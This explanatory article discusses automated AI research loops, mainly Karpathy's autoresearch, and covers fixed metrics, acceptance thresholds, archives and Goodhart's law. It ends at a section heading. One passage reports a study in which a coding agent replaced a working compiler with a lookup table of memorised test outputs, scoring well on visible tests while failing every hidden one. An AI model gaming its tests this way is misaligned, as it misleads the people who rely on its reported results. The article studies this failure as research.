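# Automated AI research loops: why they depend on a fixed problem definition, and what happens when requirements change

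## What an automated research loop is, and what it means for its ontology to be fixed

An automated research loop is an AI agent that repeatedly proposes a change to a piece of work, runs an experiment, scores the result, and keeps or discards the change, without a person intervening between steps. The agent is usually a large language model that can edit files and run programs. In machine learning, the work is often the code that trains another model, the experiment is a short training run, and the score is a single number. Engineers had automated parts of this process for years under the name AutoML, usually using random variation or an evolutionary algorithm to pick the next configuration. A language model can also read papers and earlier results, guess what might help, and write new code to test the guess.

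Several researchers hold that such a loop works as an optimisation method only after someone has decided what the agent may vary, what the experiment measures and what counts as success. They expect it to perform poorly once any of these has to change. Part of this argument is nearly a matter of logic, but another part is a claim about what current models can do, which experiments can test and which may not hold for newer models.

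### Karpathy's autoresearch

The best-known loop is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. An agent tries to improve the training code of a small language model on a single graphics processor (GPU). Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, lists three files that matter. The agent may change anything in train.py, which contains the model, the training procedure and all their settings. A person writes program.md, a page of plain-language instructions for the agent. Nobody edits prepare.py, which holds the fixed constants, the code that prepares the data, and the evaluator, which computes the score.

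In each round, the agent changes train.py and trains the model for exactly five minutes. If the score improves, the agent keeps the edit. If not, it goes back to the previous version and tries something else. That makes about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night.

The score is validation bits per byte (val_bpb): the average number of bits the trained model would need to encode each byte of text it did not train on, so lower is better. For a validation text of $B$ bytes, split into tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$ (the word fragments that a language model reads), it is

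$$\text{val\_bpb} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

Dividing by bytes allows a fair comparison between models with different vocabularies. A model with a larger vocabulary cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens, so scores per token would not be comparable. The five-minute limit similarly allows a comparison between models of different sizes. A bigger model gets through fewer training steps in that time, so it scores better only if the extra size makes up for the lost steps.

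Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped, and that the same changes sped up the training of a larger model by 11%. Karpathy's own records support the 11% figure. The *Leaderboard* for *nanochat*, his open-source project for training small language models, tracks how long a machine with eight GPUs takes to train a model that matches GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. On 9 March 2026 the time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a cut of 10.9%. In his note on that entry, Karpathy attributes all the improvements to autonomous research on a 12-layer model, which carried over to one with 24 layers. He says he used a private version of autoresearch, though, and doesn't give the number of experiments, so the figures of 700 and 20 rest on Kahn's report. Karpathy also did some of the work himself, running the larger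 model five times and deciding how far to shorten its training.

Most of what the agent found was tuning. Garry's List, a commentary site, reproduced an earlier chart from the project that shows 15 kept changes out of 83 experiments. The agent had halved the batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each update), lengthened the final phase of training in which the learning rate falls, and shortened the stretch of text that some layers can look back on. Karpathy had expected little from the agent. He said on the podcast No Priors that he had already tuned the code by hand, with two decades of practice, and that the agent still found a setting he had forgotten and others that interact with it. One user asked whether a drop in val_bpb from 0.9979 to 0.9697, just under 3%, was noticeable. Karpathy replied, according to VentureBeat, that such gains are "real and substantial".

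Other people got similar results on their own machines. A practitioner writing for O'Reilly, the technology publisher, left the loop running overnight, and it ran 40 experiments. The agent kept nine and discarded 28, and the other three crashed. Validation loss improved by 5.9%, and the biggest single gain again came from a smaller batch.

### What the ontology of a loop is

A research loop's ontology is the set of things, properties and distinctions used to state its problem, including what the agent may vary and what the experiment measures. This is narrower than the philosophical sense of the word, which is the study of what exists. The ontology of autoresearch includes layers, learning rates, batch sizes, tokens, minutes and bits per byte, but not whether what the model writes is true or what anyone who might use it needs. The problem definition consists of the ontology, the metric, the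 constraints and the rule for accepting a result. The search space is everything the agent may try.

*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) formally defines an automated research problem by four components: the material $\mathcal{M}_0$ that the agent may modify, the objective $\mathcal{O}$ for judging whether one version is better than another, and two evaluators, $\mathcal{E}_{dev}$ and $\mathcal{E}_{test}$, that apply this objective to different data. The agent can consult $\mathcal{E}_{dev}$ any number of times during the search, while $\mathcal{E}_{test}$ stays hidden and checks whether the gain carries over. In autoresearch, $\mathcal{M}_0$ is train.py, $\mathcal{O}$ is a lower val_bpb, and $\mathcal{E}_{dev}$ is the evaluator in prepare.py. The loop itself has no $\mathcal{E}_{test}$, though Karpathy's trial on the larger model partly served that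 purpose. The whole definition is set before the agent starts, and the agent has no part in choosing it.

Work on a research problem can then change in four ways, and autoresearch and nanochat supply an example of each.

The agent can try new settings within the search space. Halving the batch size is a new setting, and so is an optimiser written from scratch, because both are edits to train.py that the same evaluator scores. The agent can therefore make many kinds of changes. When critics said that Karpathy had merely rediscovered AutoML, he answered, in a post that Kahn quotes, that his loop had an "*actual* LLM writing arbitrary code".

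A person can change how the problem is represented, but the agent may not edit prepare.py, the file that fixes the vocabulary before the search begins. The default is 8,192 tokens. For people with small computers, Karpathy suggests a smaller vocabulary, down to the 256 possible bytes, at which point the model reads single bytes instead of word fragments. The old scores remain meaningful after such a change because the metric counts bytes and does not depend on the vocabulary.

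Someone can change the metric, sometimes without meaning to. In early March 2026 Karpathy switched nanochat's training data from FineWeb-EDU to NVIDIA's ClimbMix, after another contributor had noticed that it worked better. The time to match GPT-2 fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02, or 27%, more than twice the relative gain from the agent's changes a few days later. But the validation text changed along with the training text, so val_bpb no longer measured the same thing, and Karpathy notes in the *Leaderboard* that the new figure is "NOT comparable" with the earlier ones. The public version of autoresearch could not have discovered that ClimbMix worked better, because its data are set in prepare.py, which the agent is not allowed to edit. Even an agent with permission to swap the data could not have told from val_bpb whether the swap had helped, since more predictable text lowers the number without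 improving the model. Karpathy could tell because he also had CORE, a score that combines 22 separate tests, which stayed the same when the data changed.

Finally, a new requirement can come from outside the loop, as when a user needs the model to train on a laptop. Five minutes on a laptop allow far less training than five minutes on a data-centre GPU, so the best model for one is probably not the best for the other. Karpathy lists a related drawback of the fixed time budget, which is that results from different machines can't be compared. Other requirements are not numbers. A change enters the nanochat leaderboard only if it also works for models of other sizes, and Karpathy may reject it if it bloats the code or looks too esoteric. A loop that scores one model on one number doesn't measure how a change affects models of other sizes or how much it complicates the code.

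The new setting is ordinary search, but the other three changes alter the problem definition. If such a change also makes new scores incomparable with earlier ones, as the new data did for val_bpb, it is discontinuous. A discontinuous change that comes from outside the loop is a requirement change. The vocabulary example shows that a loop can sometimes keep working after its ontology changes, provided the metric was designed not to depend on what changed.

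A problem definition has to stay fixed on the machine as well as in the instructions, because a change that nobody decided on can still do damage. In the run described by O'Reilly, a linter (a program that tidies code automatically) reset one learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 every time the agent saved train.py. For about four hours, the agent kept proposing ideas and logging plausible numbers for experiments it had not specified.

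### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Search needs comparable scores. A loop that keeps the better of two versions must be able to rank them.
2. Comparable scores need a fixed problem definition. Two numbers rank two versions only if both came from the same measurement under the same conditions.
3. Important research often changes the problem definition.
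4. Current agents seldom make that change well unprompted.

Therefore, a research loop that runs on a current agent will improve results within its original problem definition, but will do badly at research that needs a new definition unless a person supplies one.

Premises 1 and 2 concern logic, premise 3 concerns science, and premise 4 is an observation about particular models that can go out of date. The first two support the claim that loops need a fixed ontology, though the vocabulary example means this claim needs a qualification. They do not show that a loop must break when the definition changes. It could stop, adopt the new definition, rescore its best earlier results and continue, which is roughly what Karpathy did by hand after the data changed. The claim that loops fail when requirements change depends on premise 4.

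The four do not all come from one author. The first two underlie an observation by Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026) in *pAI/MSc*, a report on a system that helps to write machine-learning papers. They trace many recent successes of research agents, including autoresearch, to a bounded domain, a short evaluation and an automatic objective. Academic research, in their view, weakens all three conditions. The significance of a result may become clear only years later, and in open-ended work "evaluation itself becomes part of the problem". *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey, similarly considers autonomy more credible where a program can run and check the results quickly than where evidence comes late or from physical experiments. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves code against a metric written by a human expert, also depends on the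 expert having already got the metric right.

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, come closest to making the whole argument. They grant that AI does well on problems that people have stated well, with the constraints known in advance. Their main example of a problem without these features is the search for a solid electrolyte for batteries. A model can propose materials that conduct ions well, but someone has to judge whether conductivity, stability or ease of manufacture is the bottleneck. Because the answer can shift as results come in, they call the proper reward "non-stationary". To the objection that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, already made a great discovery, they reply that biologists had stated its problem formally fifty years earlier, with a clear test of success. They confine the argument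 to the natural sciences and do not dispute claims of autonomy in mathematics, where software can check a proof in seconds.

Bisht and colleagues also expect that larger models and better harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools, files and memory) will not close the gap on their own. This forecast is much less secure than their account of how scientists choose problems. They offer one relevant experiment, in which they asked twelve models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI for new hypotheses based on about a hundred published papers. On the materials-science papers, answers from different providers were nearly as similar (0.64 on a scale where 1 means identical) as repeated answers from a single model (0.72). Models that give such similar answers may be poor at finding unusual ways to frame a problem, though the experiment did not test reframing.

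More direct evidence for premise 4 comes from people who have run loops. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026), a study of retrieval for telecom support tickets, found that agents without explicit guidance adjusted standard settings such as the learning rate. When the researchers listed broader options, the agents mostly switched between them and wrote little new code. Prime Intellect, a company that ran Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's Codex on a public training contest, found them very good at sweeping settings and combining known methods, but short of new ideas unless they could draw on human records. Most of this evidence concerns originality within a given search space, which is a smaller step than changing the definition. The closest match is *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), in which the agent never questioned its metric in six runs over about ten weeks. That study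 leaves open whether present models could learn to do so.

Karpathy is more optimistic. In a post that Kahn quotes, he wrote that any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, or that has a more efficient stand-in such as the score of a smaller model, "can be autoresearched by an agent swarm". He expects every leading AI laboratory to work this way. His claim about metrics is compatible with premises 1 and 2, since it starts from a metric someone already cares about. He expects less where no such metric exists. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* quotes him as saying, "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse".

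Other systems give the agent more of the work. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, which generates its own research ideas, runs the experiments, writes the paper and reviews it, and in one mode does so without starting code from a person. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference. The workshop accepts 70% of submissions, so this is modest evidence of quality, but the system did choose its own question. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (2026), an agent writes new proxy objectives during the search, which autoresearch does not allow, but the research goal that those proxies estimate stays the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to its own models, and adds that a system able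 to design its own successor does not yet exist and is not inevitable.

On No Priors, Karpathy also discussed having agents improve program.md, the instructions that a person now writes. Different instructions would lead to different rates of progress, so a second loop could search for the best ones. This would be only partly an outer loop, because an outer loop in the full sense decides what objective the inner loop should optimise. A search over instructions would still need a score to compare them, and the obvious candidate is progress on the metric the inner loop already has.

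## Why keeping or discarding changes requires a fixed measure

Every research loop, whether it searches over code or instructions, can be written as a short algorithm. Let $x$ be the current best version and $f$ a score where lower is better, such as a loss.

1. Start with a version $x$ and measure $f(x)$.
2. Propose a changed version $x'$.
3. Measure $f(x')$.
4. If $f(x) - f(x') > \tau$, replace $x$ with $x'$. Otherwise discard $x'$.
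5. Return to step 2.

The loop keeps a change only if its gain exceeds the threshold $\tau$. With $\tau = 0$, the loop keeps any improvement, as Karpathy's autoresearch does.

The rule is useful because gains add up. After $k$ accepted changes, the latest version beats the first by more than $k\tau$, since each version beat its predecessor by more than $\tau$ on the same scale. For the same reason, the loop can never return to a version it has replaced. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026), an analysis of language-model systems that rewrite their own prompts, extends this result to noisy scores. If the threshold is larger than the error in the measured gain, then with high probability every accepted change is a real improvement and the loop never returns to a replaced version.

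Without a single score, a research loop can accept a series of improvements and end up where it started. Suppose a loop keeps whichever version wins on most of three tests, where higher is better. Version P scores 3, 2 and 1, Q scores 1, 3 and 2, and R scores 2, 1 and 3. Q beats P on the second and third tests, R beats Q on the first and third, and P beats R on the first and second. The loop can therefore go from P to Q to R and back to P, with each change counted as an improvement. A measure that changes during the search can have the same effect, because the loop may replace P with Q under one measure and Q with P under the next.

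### What the comparison assumes

The two numbers in step 4 must come from the same function, including small choices such as how it combines results from different files. Smith (2026), in *Autoresearch, Claude and Constrained Optimization*, had Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, improve a file compressor over ten rounds. The score was the total compressed size divided by the total original size, so lower was better. Smith had also considered averaging the percentages for the individual files, which can rank versions differently. Suppose the test set has one file of 100 MB and one of 1 MB. A version that shrinks the large file to 50 MB and leaves the small one unchanged scores about 50% on the total and 75% on the average. A version that shrinks them to 60 MB and 0.2 MB scores about 60% on the total and 40% on the average. If Smith had switched formulas halfway through, the loop could have reversed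 an earlier decision although neither program had changed.

A score based on running time would rate the same program differently at different points in a search, because other processes slow the machine down by varying amounts. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026), which searches for programs that rank documents, measures efficiency by the number of tokens a program uses instead of the seconds it takes.

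*LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (2026) describes a loop whose acceptance rule the researchers changed partway through. The loop tuned a prompt that language models used to rate the stance of scientific texts. The prompt's fifth version scored 0.81, but 98% of the ratings were exactly at the midpoint of a band, so the models were barely using the scale. At the ninth version, the researchers added checks that penalised this. The score fell, and the prompt they finally accepted scored 0.763. Ranking all the versions by that score alone would put the fifth first, even though the new checks were meant to exclude it.

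Both versions should also be scored on the same test items. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied loops in which small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. A set of $n$ items can resolve only differences of about $\sqrt{v/n}$ or more, where $v$ is the per-item variance of the difference between the two versions. With $v = 0.1$, a value within the range they measured, 16 items can resolve differences of about 8 percentage points, and 256 items about 2.

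The items can change between decisions, however. One procedure that Hamm and Zhang analyse draws new items for every decision and scores both versions on them. Reusing one set requires fewer items, but the loop then favours versions that happen to suit those items. In Hu and Tang's main study, the final versions scored 13 to 20 points higher on a reused set of 16 items than on held-out items. With a reused set of 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

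A higher threshold keeps out some lucky changes, but it also rejects more useful ones. *ScienceClaw* (2026), a benchmark for self-improving science agents, calculates this tradeoff for two test episodes. In its example, a change with no real effect improves each episode with probability 0.1 and worsens it with probability 0.1. If the loop accepts any net gain, this change passes with probability $2(0.1)(0.8) + 0.1^2 = 0.17$. If both episodes must improve, it passes with probability 0.01. But the stricter rule also lowers the chance of accepting a useful change. One that improves each episode with probability 0.5 and worsens it with probability 0.1 passes with probability 0.25 instead of 0.65.

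The best threshold therefore depends on how good the proposals are. For a single decision with independent errors, Hu and Tang give it as

$$\tau^* = -\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the average true effect of a proposal, $e$ the measurement error and $s$ the spread of true effects. If the average proposal does 2 points of harm, the error is 4 points and the spread is 2, a change should look 8 points better before the loop keeps it. In their experiments most proposals after the first were indeed harmful. Even so, none of the stricter rules they tested beat the simple rule over whole runs, so more test items look like a safer remedy than a cleverer threshold.

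The budget must also be the same for every candidate, which is why autoresearch has a five-minute limit. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on autoresearch, gives every candidate the same type of GPU, the same random seed and at most 600 seconds of training.

Finally, the score has to arrive in time to guide the next proposal. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that their system can use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate each new program, but that progress slows unless many machines share the work. If evaluations took 100 hours each and ran one after another, only 87 would fit in a year. Autoresearch completes that many rounds in a little over seven hours. AlphaEvolve also saves time by running easy tests first and giving the harder ones only to programs that pass.

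### How a new limit reverses the ranking

Suppose a loop is lowering the loss of a small language model, with an improvement threshold of 0.002. The harness also records each version's latency (its response time), but the acceptance rule doesn't use it.

| Order | Version | Loss | Latency | Decision at the time | Under a limit of 11 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.000 | 10 ms | Start | Allowed |
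| 2 | B | 0.990 | 12 ms | Keep | Too slow |
| 3 | D | 0.995 | 10 ms | Discard (worse than B) | Allowed, and now the best |
| 4 | C | 0.980 | 15 ms | Keep | Too slow |

Then a user needs every response within 11 ms. The new measure is

$$f'(x) = \begin{cases} \text{loss}(x) & \text{if latency}(x) \le 11 \text{ ms} \\ \infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Every loss in the table is still correct, but B and C are now excluded, so the ranking has changed from C, B, D, A to D, A. If the harness saved only the current best, it has only C, which is no longer usable. If it saved all the accepted versions, the loop can go back to A. Recovering D also requires a log of the discarded versions.

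The loop kept B because B beat A, and kept C because C beat B, but neither reason holds under the new measure. Its later experiments also had the wrong starting points, since every proposal after the second row started from B or C and none started from D.

The logged versions are still available, so the loop can score them again. Parts of the rejected work may still be useful too. If some of the edits that turned B into C lowered the loss without adding delay, the agent can apply them to D. It should measure D again before building on it, because the best of many noisy scores is probably due partly to luck.

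D is missing from the chain partly because of when the agent proposed it. If the agent had proposed D before B, the loop would have accepted and saved it, because 0.995 improves on 1.000 by more than the threshold.

Someone who foresaw that latency might matter could have added a second check to limit it, but the result would depend on which version the check used for comparison. Suppose the rule forbids any version more than 3 ms slower than the current one. B adds 2 ms and C adds another 3 ms, so both pass, and together they make the model 5 ms slower. If the rule compares each version with A instead, it rejects C. Hamm and Zhang prove that small losses can accumulate when measured against a moving reference, but stay bounded when measured against a fixed one. They also ran a prompt-editing loop on several categories of reasoning task. With no check on the categories, performance in some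 category fell at some stage while the average rose in 13 of 30 runs. With a check against the starting level or the best level so far, this happened in none of 30 runs.

### What an archive can save

Many systems reduce the damage by keeping more than one version. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a database of earlier programs. In each round, it selects a parent program and some others as examples, prompts a language model to edit the parent, and stores the new program with its scores. Novikov and colleagues say that the database combines islands, which are groups of programs that evolve separately, with an algorithm called MAP-Elites.

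MAP-Elites is a quality-diversity search method, which means it looks for many good solutions of different kinds. As Mouret and Clune (2015) describe it in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, the user chooses a performance measure and a few features. For a robot, the performance measure might be speed, and the features might be height and weight. The algorithm divides the features into a grid and keeps the best solution it has found in each cell. It adds a new solution if the cell is empty or if the new solution performs better than the one already there, which it then discards.

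If the grid sorted programs by latency into cells for up to 11 ms, 11 to 13 ms and over 13 ms, those cells would hold D, B and C respectively. The new limit would rule out B and C and leave D ready for use. But if the first cell had covered everything up to 12.5 ms, B would have fallen into the same cell as D and replaced it. A grid based on other features would keep D only by chance. For example, *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes the grid in OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve. That grid can sort programs by complexity and diversity, so it would keep D only if D's code happened to put it in a different cell from B and C.

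A Pareto archive keeps every version unless another is at least as good on all the measures and better on at least one, so it needs no cell boundaries. In the example, it would keep B, C and D and drop only A, which D matches on latency and beats on loss. *EvoRank* (2026), a system for ranking search results, uses such an archive for two measures of ranking quality and one of revenue. *Evolving Loop Programs* (2026) shows how the choice of measures limits what the archive can offer. Its search for both quality and speed produces a set of programs ranging from fast to accurate. In a search on text tasks that measures only quality, latency affects neither the ranking nor the feedback to the language model.

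The simplest protection is to keep everything. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) stores every version the agent submits, alongside its grid, and *CUCo* (2026) stores even the candidates that fail its early tests. Smith's script added a round's main figures to the results file only if the score had improved, so the file would have had no entry for D.

Even a complete log helps only if someone can find out how each version does on the new requirement. In the easiest case, the harness has already recorded this. *RankEvolve* (Nian, Park and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to evolve programs that search document collections. Its fitness score combines two measures of search quality, but its database also stores each program's latency. If a latency limit were added later, the researchers could filter the stored programs without running anything.

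In other cases the property is not on record, but the loop can measure it. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used simulation to build an archive of about 13,000 ways for a six-legged robot to walk. Then they damaged the robot, for example by removing a leg. The archive contained no speeds for a damaged robot, so the robot tried a few promising gaits and updated its estimates for similar ones. This typically took eight trials and about a minute. With one leg missing, the robot reached 0.21 metres per second, against 0.04 for a standard hand-designed gait. The method worked about as well when the researchers picked the features of the archive at random, so they did not have to foresee the damage. The damage changed only the robot, and the goal was still to walk fast.

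An archive of past versions doesn't help with a new limit if every stored version breaks it, or if the limited property wasn't recorded and can no longer be measured, for example because the log contains losses but the code is gone. Mouret and Clune note that MAP-Elites may leave some cells empty, either because no solution of that kind exists or because the search failed to find one.

Keeping a diverse set of programs is best understood as insurance against a change in the measure, because it doesn't reliably improve results while the measure stays the same. Chen and colleagues compared six agent harnesses on nine targets, using Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. One harness, Sequential Search, keeps a single program and tries one change at a time, much like the algorithm at the start of this section. It came second with both models. An evolutionary harness came first with GPT-6 Astra but fourth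 with Opus 5, and a harness with an archive designed to preserve diversity came last with Opus 5.

### A fixed evaluator does not require a fixed search space

The acceptance rule uses only the score of $x'$, not how the agent arrived at $x'$, so Hamm and Zhang's guarantees hold for any method of proposing changes. The evaluator has to stay fixed while the loop compares versions, but the range of changes the agent may try can grow.

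In classical automated machine learning, a person fixes the list of settings and their ranges, such as 4 to 12 layers and a learning rate between 0.0001 and 0.1, and a program searches for the best combination. An agent that edits code can add a setting that nobody listed or replace the component that an existing setting controls.

In its work on matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 models to edit a program that searched by gradient descent for ways to multiply two matrices with few scalar multiplications. Over 15 rounds of edits, it changed the optimiser, the loss function that the program minimised internally, and even the list of settings that the program searched. Throughout, the evaluator scored the programs by how few multiplications their solutions needed. A loss function can therefore change during the search if it is part of the program being tested rather than part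 of the test. The search space was still limited, since AlphaEvolve may edit only the blocks of code that users mark.

The benchmark by Chen and colleagues allows a rough comparison of the two approaches. It includes a classical method, the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE), which uses earlier results to choose the next settings from a predefined list. TPE finished last, with an Elo rating (a score based on pairwise comparisons) of 1039, while the six agent harnesses running Opus 5 scored between 1350 and 1729. The gap was widest for the memory a model needs for each active request. TPE cut it from 33,790 to 17,790 KiB, while every agent harness cut it to below 500 KiB. The researchers had taken TPE from work on lowering validation loss, so its list of settings may not have suited the other targets.

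Nian and colleagues varied how freely the search could edit the code while keeping the evaluator the same. They started from BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a query. After 200 steps, the search had raised the score from 40.30 to 42.87 with the most constrained code structure, 43.31 with a looser one and 44.35 with free-form code. On 16 datasets that the search had not used, the looser structure scored 51.33, free-form code 51.20 and the most constrained structure 50.47. The order is only suggestive because each setting has just one reported result, but the extra freedom did not make the scores harder to compare.

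### How long the measure has to stay fixed

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes improvement against a fixed external evaluator from open-ended improvement, in which a system also changes the criteria and has no fixed standard to return to. The acceptance rule also allows an intermediate case, in which a search uses measure $f_1$ for one stretch, $f_2$ for the next and so on. After each change of measure, the loop must rescore its current best version and any useful archived ones before it accepts anything new.

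Rescoring 50 archived versions at five minutes each takes just over four hours. If the measure changes after every 60 experiments, rescoring leaves only ten for new ideas. *Dynamic Quality-Diversity Search* (2024), a study of archives in changing environments, notes that rescoring everything gives the most accurate archive but uses the most computing time. It tests a method that uses less by rechecking only the stored solutions that a new candidate might replace.

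Gains measured before and after the change from $f_1$ to $f_2$ also can't be added together. A 5% gain under $f_1$ and a 3% gain under $f_2$ do not make an 8% gain under either. Comparing the first version with the last requires a measure that stayed valid throughout, as CORE did when Karpathy changed the training data for nanochat.

Ideas found under one measure can be useful under another, even when the scores do not carry over. Chen, Ge and colleagues gave a new search for model quality the discoveries their agents had made while pursuing the nine efficiency targets. The resulting model scored 0.9112 bits per byte, compared with 0.9295 for a reference model of nearly the same size. They did not report a quality search of equal length without those discoveries, so it is unclear how much the earlier work contributed.

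The measure used to keep or discard changes must stay fixed during each stretch of search, but it can change between stretches. People who use AlphaEvolve already work this way. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematical discovery with the system, reports that experts spent many months finding hidden constraints and refining what they asked it to optimise. In a two-level system, an outer loop can revise the objective instead of a person, as long as each objective stays fixed while the inner loop compares versions.

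## What a loop does when its metric is the wrong one

A fixed metric lets a research loop accumulate mistakes as well as gains. The metric is usually a proxy for a goal it doesn't fully capture. Bits per byte stands in for a good language model, and a test suite stands in for working software. The acceptance rule checks only the proxy, so the loop keeps a change that improves the number even if it does nothing for the goal. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people start to optimise it.

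### How much of a high score is error

Suppose that higher scores are better and that a candidate's score $P$ is its true value $V$ plus an error $E$. Let $V$ and $E$ be independent and normal, with mean zero and the same variance. If a candidate scores 4, its expected true value is 2. The value and the error enter the sum on equal terms, so on average each accounts for half of it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula, which for means of zero is

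$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid P = p] = p\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}.$$

If the error has three times the variance of the true value, a score of 4 means an expected value of only 1.

Measuring again doesn't reduce proxy error the way it reduces noise from having too few test items. Proxy error is what the metric gets wrong about this particular candidate, so a second test gives 4 again.

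Under this formula, a candidate that scores 4 has a higher expected true value than one that scores 3, so a loop that keeps the higher score is right on average and only overstates its progress. Gao and colleagues point out that under these assumptions the true value can never fall as the proxy rises. In their experiments it sometimes fell, so at least one assumption must have failed.

If a metric's errors follow a normal distribution, very large errors are extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that when large errors are more common, as under a power law, the metric can become negatively correlated with the goal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if the error has a heavy tail and the true value a sufficiently lighter one, selecting for ever higher scores brings the expected true value back to the average of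 all candidates. As a rough illustration, suppose a bug in the evaluator adds 100 points to one candidate in ten thousand, whatever its quality. A search over a hundred candidates will probably never trigger the bug, but a search over tens of thousands probably will, and the candidate that triggers it will win even if it is mediocre.

The independence assumption can also fail. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops it and finds that when value and error are both normally distributed, the result depends on their covariance. The numerator of the formula becomes $\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Cov}(V,E)$, and the denominator becomes the variance of the whole score. Suppose the true value has a standard deviation of 1, the error has one of 2, and their correlation is −0.8, so that the metric mostly overrates bad candidates. The multiplier is then $(1-1.6)/1.8$, or −1/3, and a candidate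 that scores 4 has an expected true value of about −1.3. A loop that keeps higher-scoring candidates therefore makes the expected true value worse, even without heavy tails.

### When the search finds another route to a high score

An agent that reads the evaluator's code and failure reports can look for changes that raise the proxy in ways unrelated to the goal, instead of drawing candidates at random. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of rational agents, lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, a classification it takes from Manheim and Garrabrant. In the regressional one, the score is a noisy guide to the goal, and the remedy is in principle to discount high scores, as the formula does. The other three are harder to correct, because the usual relation between proxy and goal breaks down at extreme scores, was never causal, or fails when another agent exploits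 it. Discounting a score by half doesn't help if the score has lost its connection to the goal, and more search then makes matters worse.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with two sets of tests. The agent could see and run tests of single features. Hidden tests combined the same features, as a real user would, without adding requirements. When asked for a C compiler, Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex at one point wrote a real one of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same search, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The resulting "compiler" looked up its input in the table and printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search selected this version, as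 would any rule that keeps the program with the higher visible score.

Longer searches also did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores. With Codex and with Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), the typical gap grew in the later steps. When Zhao and colleagues compared ways of organising the search, Karpathy's autoresearch method had a flatter typical gap over time, but the gap never reached zero.

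Most loops go wrong less dramatically. In *Beneath the Diff*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a version of autoresearch with Claude Opus 4.7 for 300 rounds on four language tasks, and scored the results on related tests that the agent never saw. By the end, gains on the loop's own metric were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as gains on those tests. In the task closest to Karpathy's, the loop cut the loss by 0.142 on its own metric and by 0.058 on other text. Some of this gap may be normal, since a setting tuned on one kind of text may not help as much on another.

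Stronger evidence comes from a comparison with random search, in which the researchers picked edits at random from a pool the model had proposed in its first round. On the same task, random search lowered the loop's own loss by only 0.073, but 78% of that gain (about 0.057) carried over to the unseen tests. The agent's adaptive search nearly doubled the gain on the loop's own loss but added almost nothing on the unseen tests. On the other three tasks, though, the agent beat random search on the unseen tests by roughly 7 to 23%.

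### A better average and a broken model

A metric can also mislead by averaging over things that matter separately. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) calls the result aggregate-verifier inversion, in which the overall score ranks one candidate first but the score's components show that another is better.

One example is a model of the world's vegetation that predicts how much land burns. An agent running GPT-5.5 tried to improve its fire formula using a fixed set of inputs, such as dryness, rainfall and temperature. The existing model predicted too much fire in several regions that seldom burn. Lowering the predictions everywhere can reduce this error, but it can also lower them in the northern boreal forests, which do burn.

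The agent produced two serious candidates of the same type. The more aggressive one had the highest overall score, 0.6774, compared with 0.6767 for the gentler one. But its score for the boreal regions fell by 0.086, while the gentler one's fell by only 0.004. Such a loss is easy to miss in an average. If a region has a twentieth of the weight, a drop of 0.086 there lowers the average by 0.0043, and a gain of 0.005 everywhere else more than offsets it.

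Srinivasan and Paragiri regard the 0.0007 difference between the overall scores as noise. Both candidates scored within 0.006 of the starting model. A loop with no improvement threshold would still keep the aggressive formula. With a threshold above the noise, the choice between the two would depend on which one the agent found first.

This result shows that inversion can happen but gives little indication of how often. It comes from one clean run, on a task the researchers chose because it is prone to the problem. The same arithmetic applies, though, wherever the important cases are rare. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a loop that revised its own prompts for finding symptoms in patient records. Only 3% of the patients had brain fog after COVID, so answering "no" for every patient would have been 97% accurate. At one stage,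 the loop reached 95% accuracy on this symptom without detecting a single case.

### The same loop with two different agents

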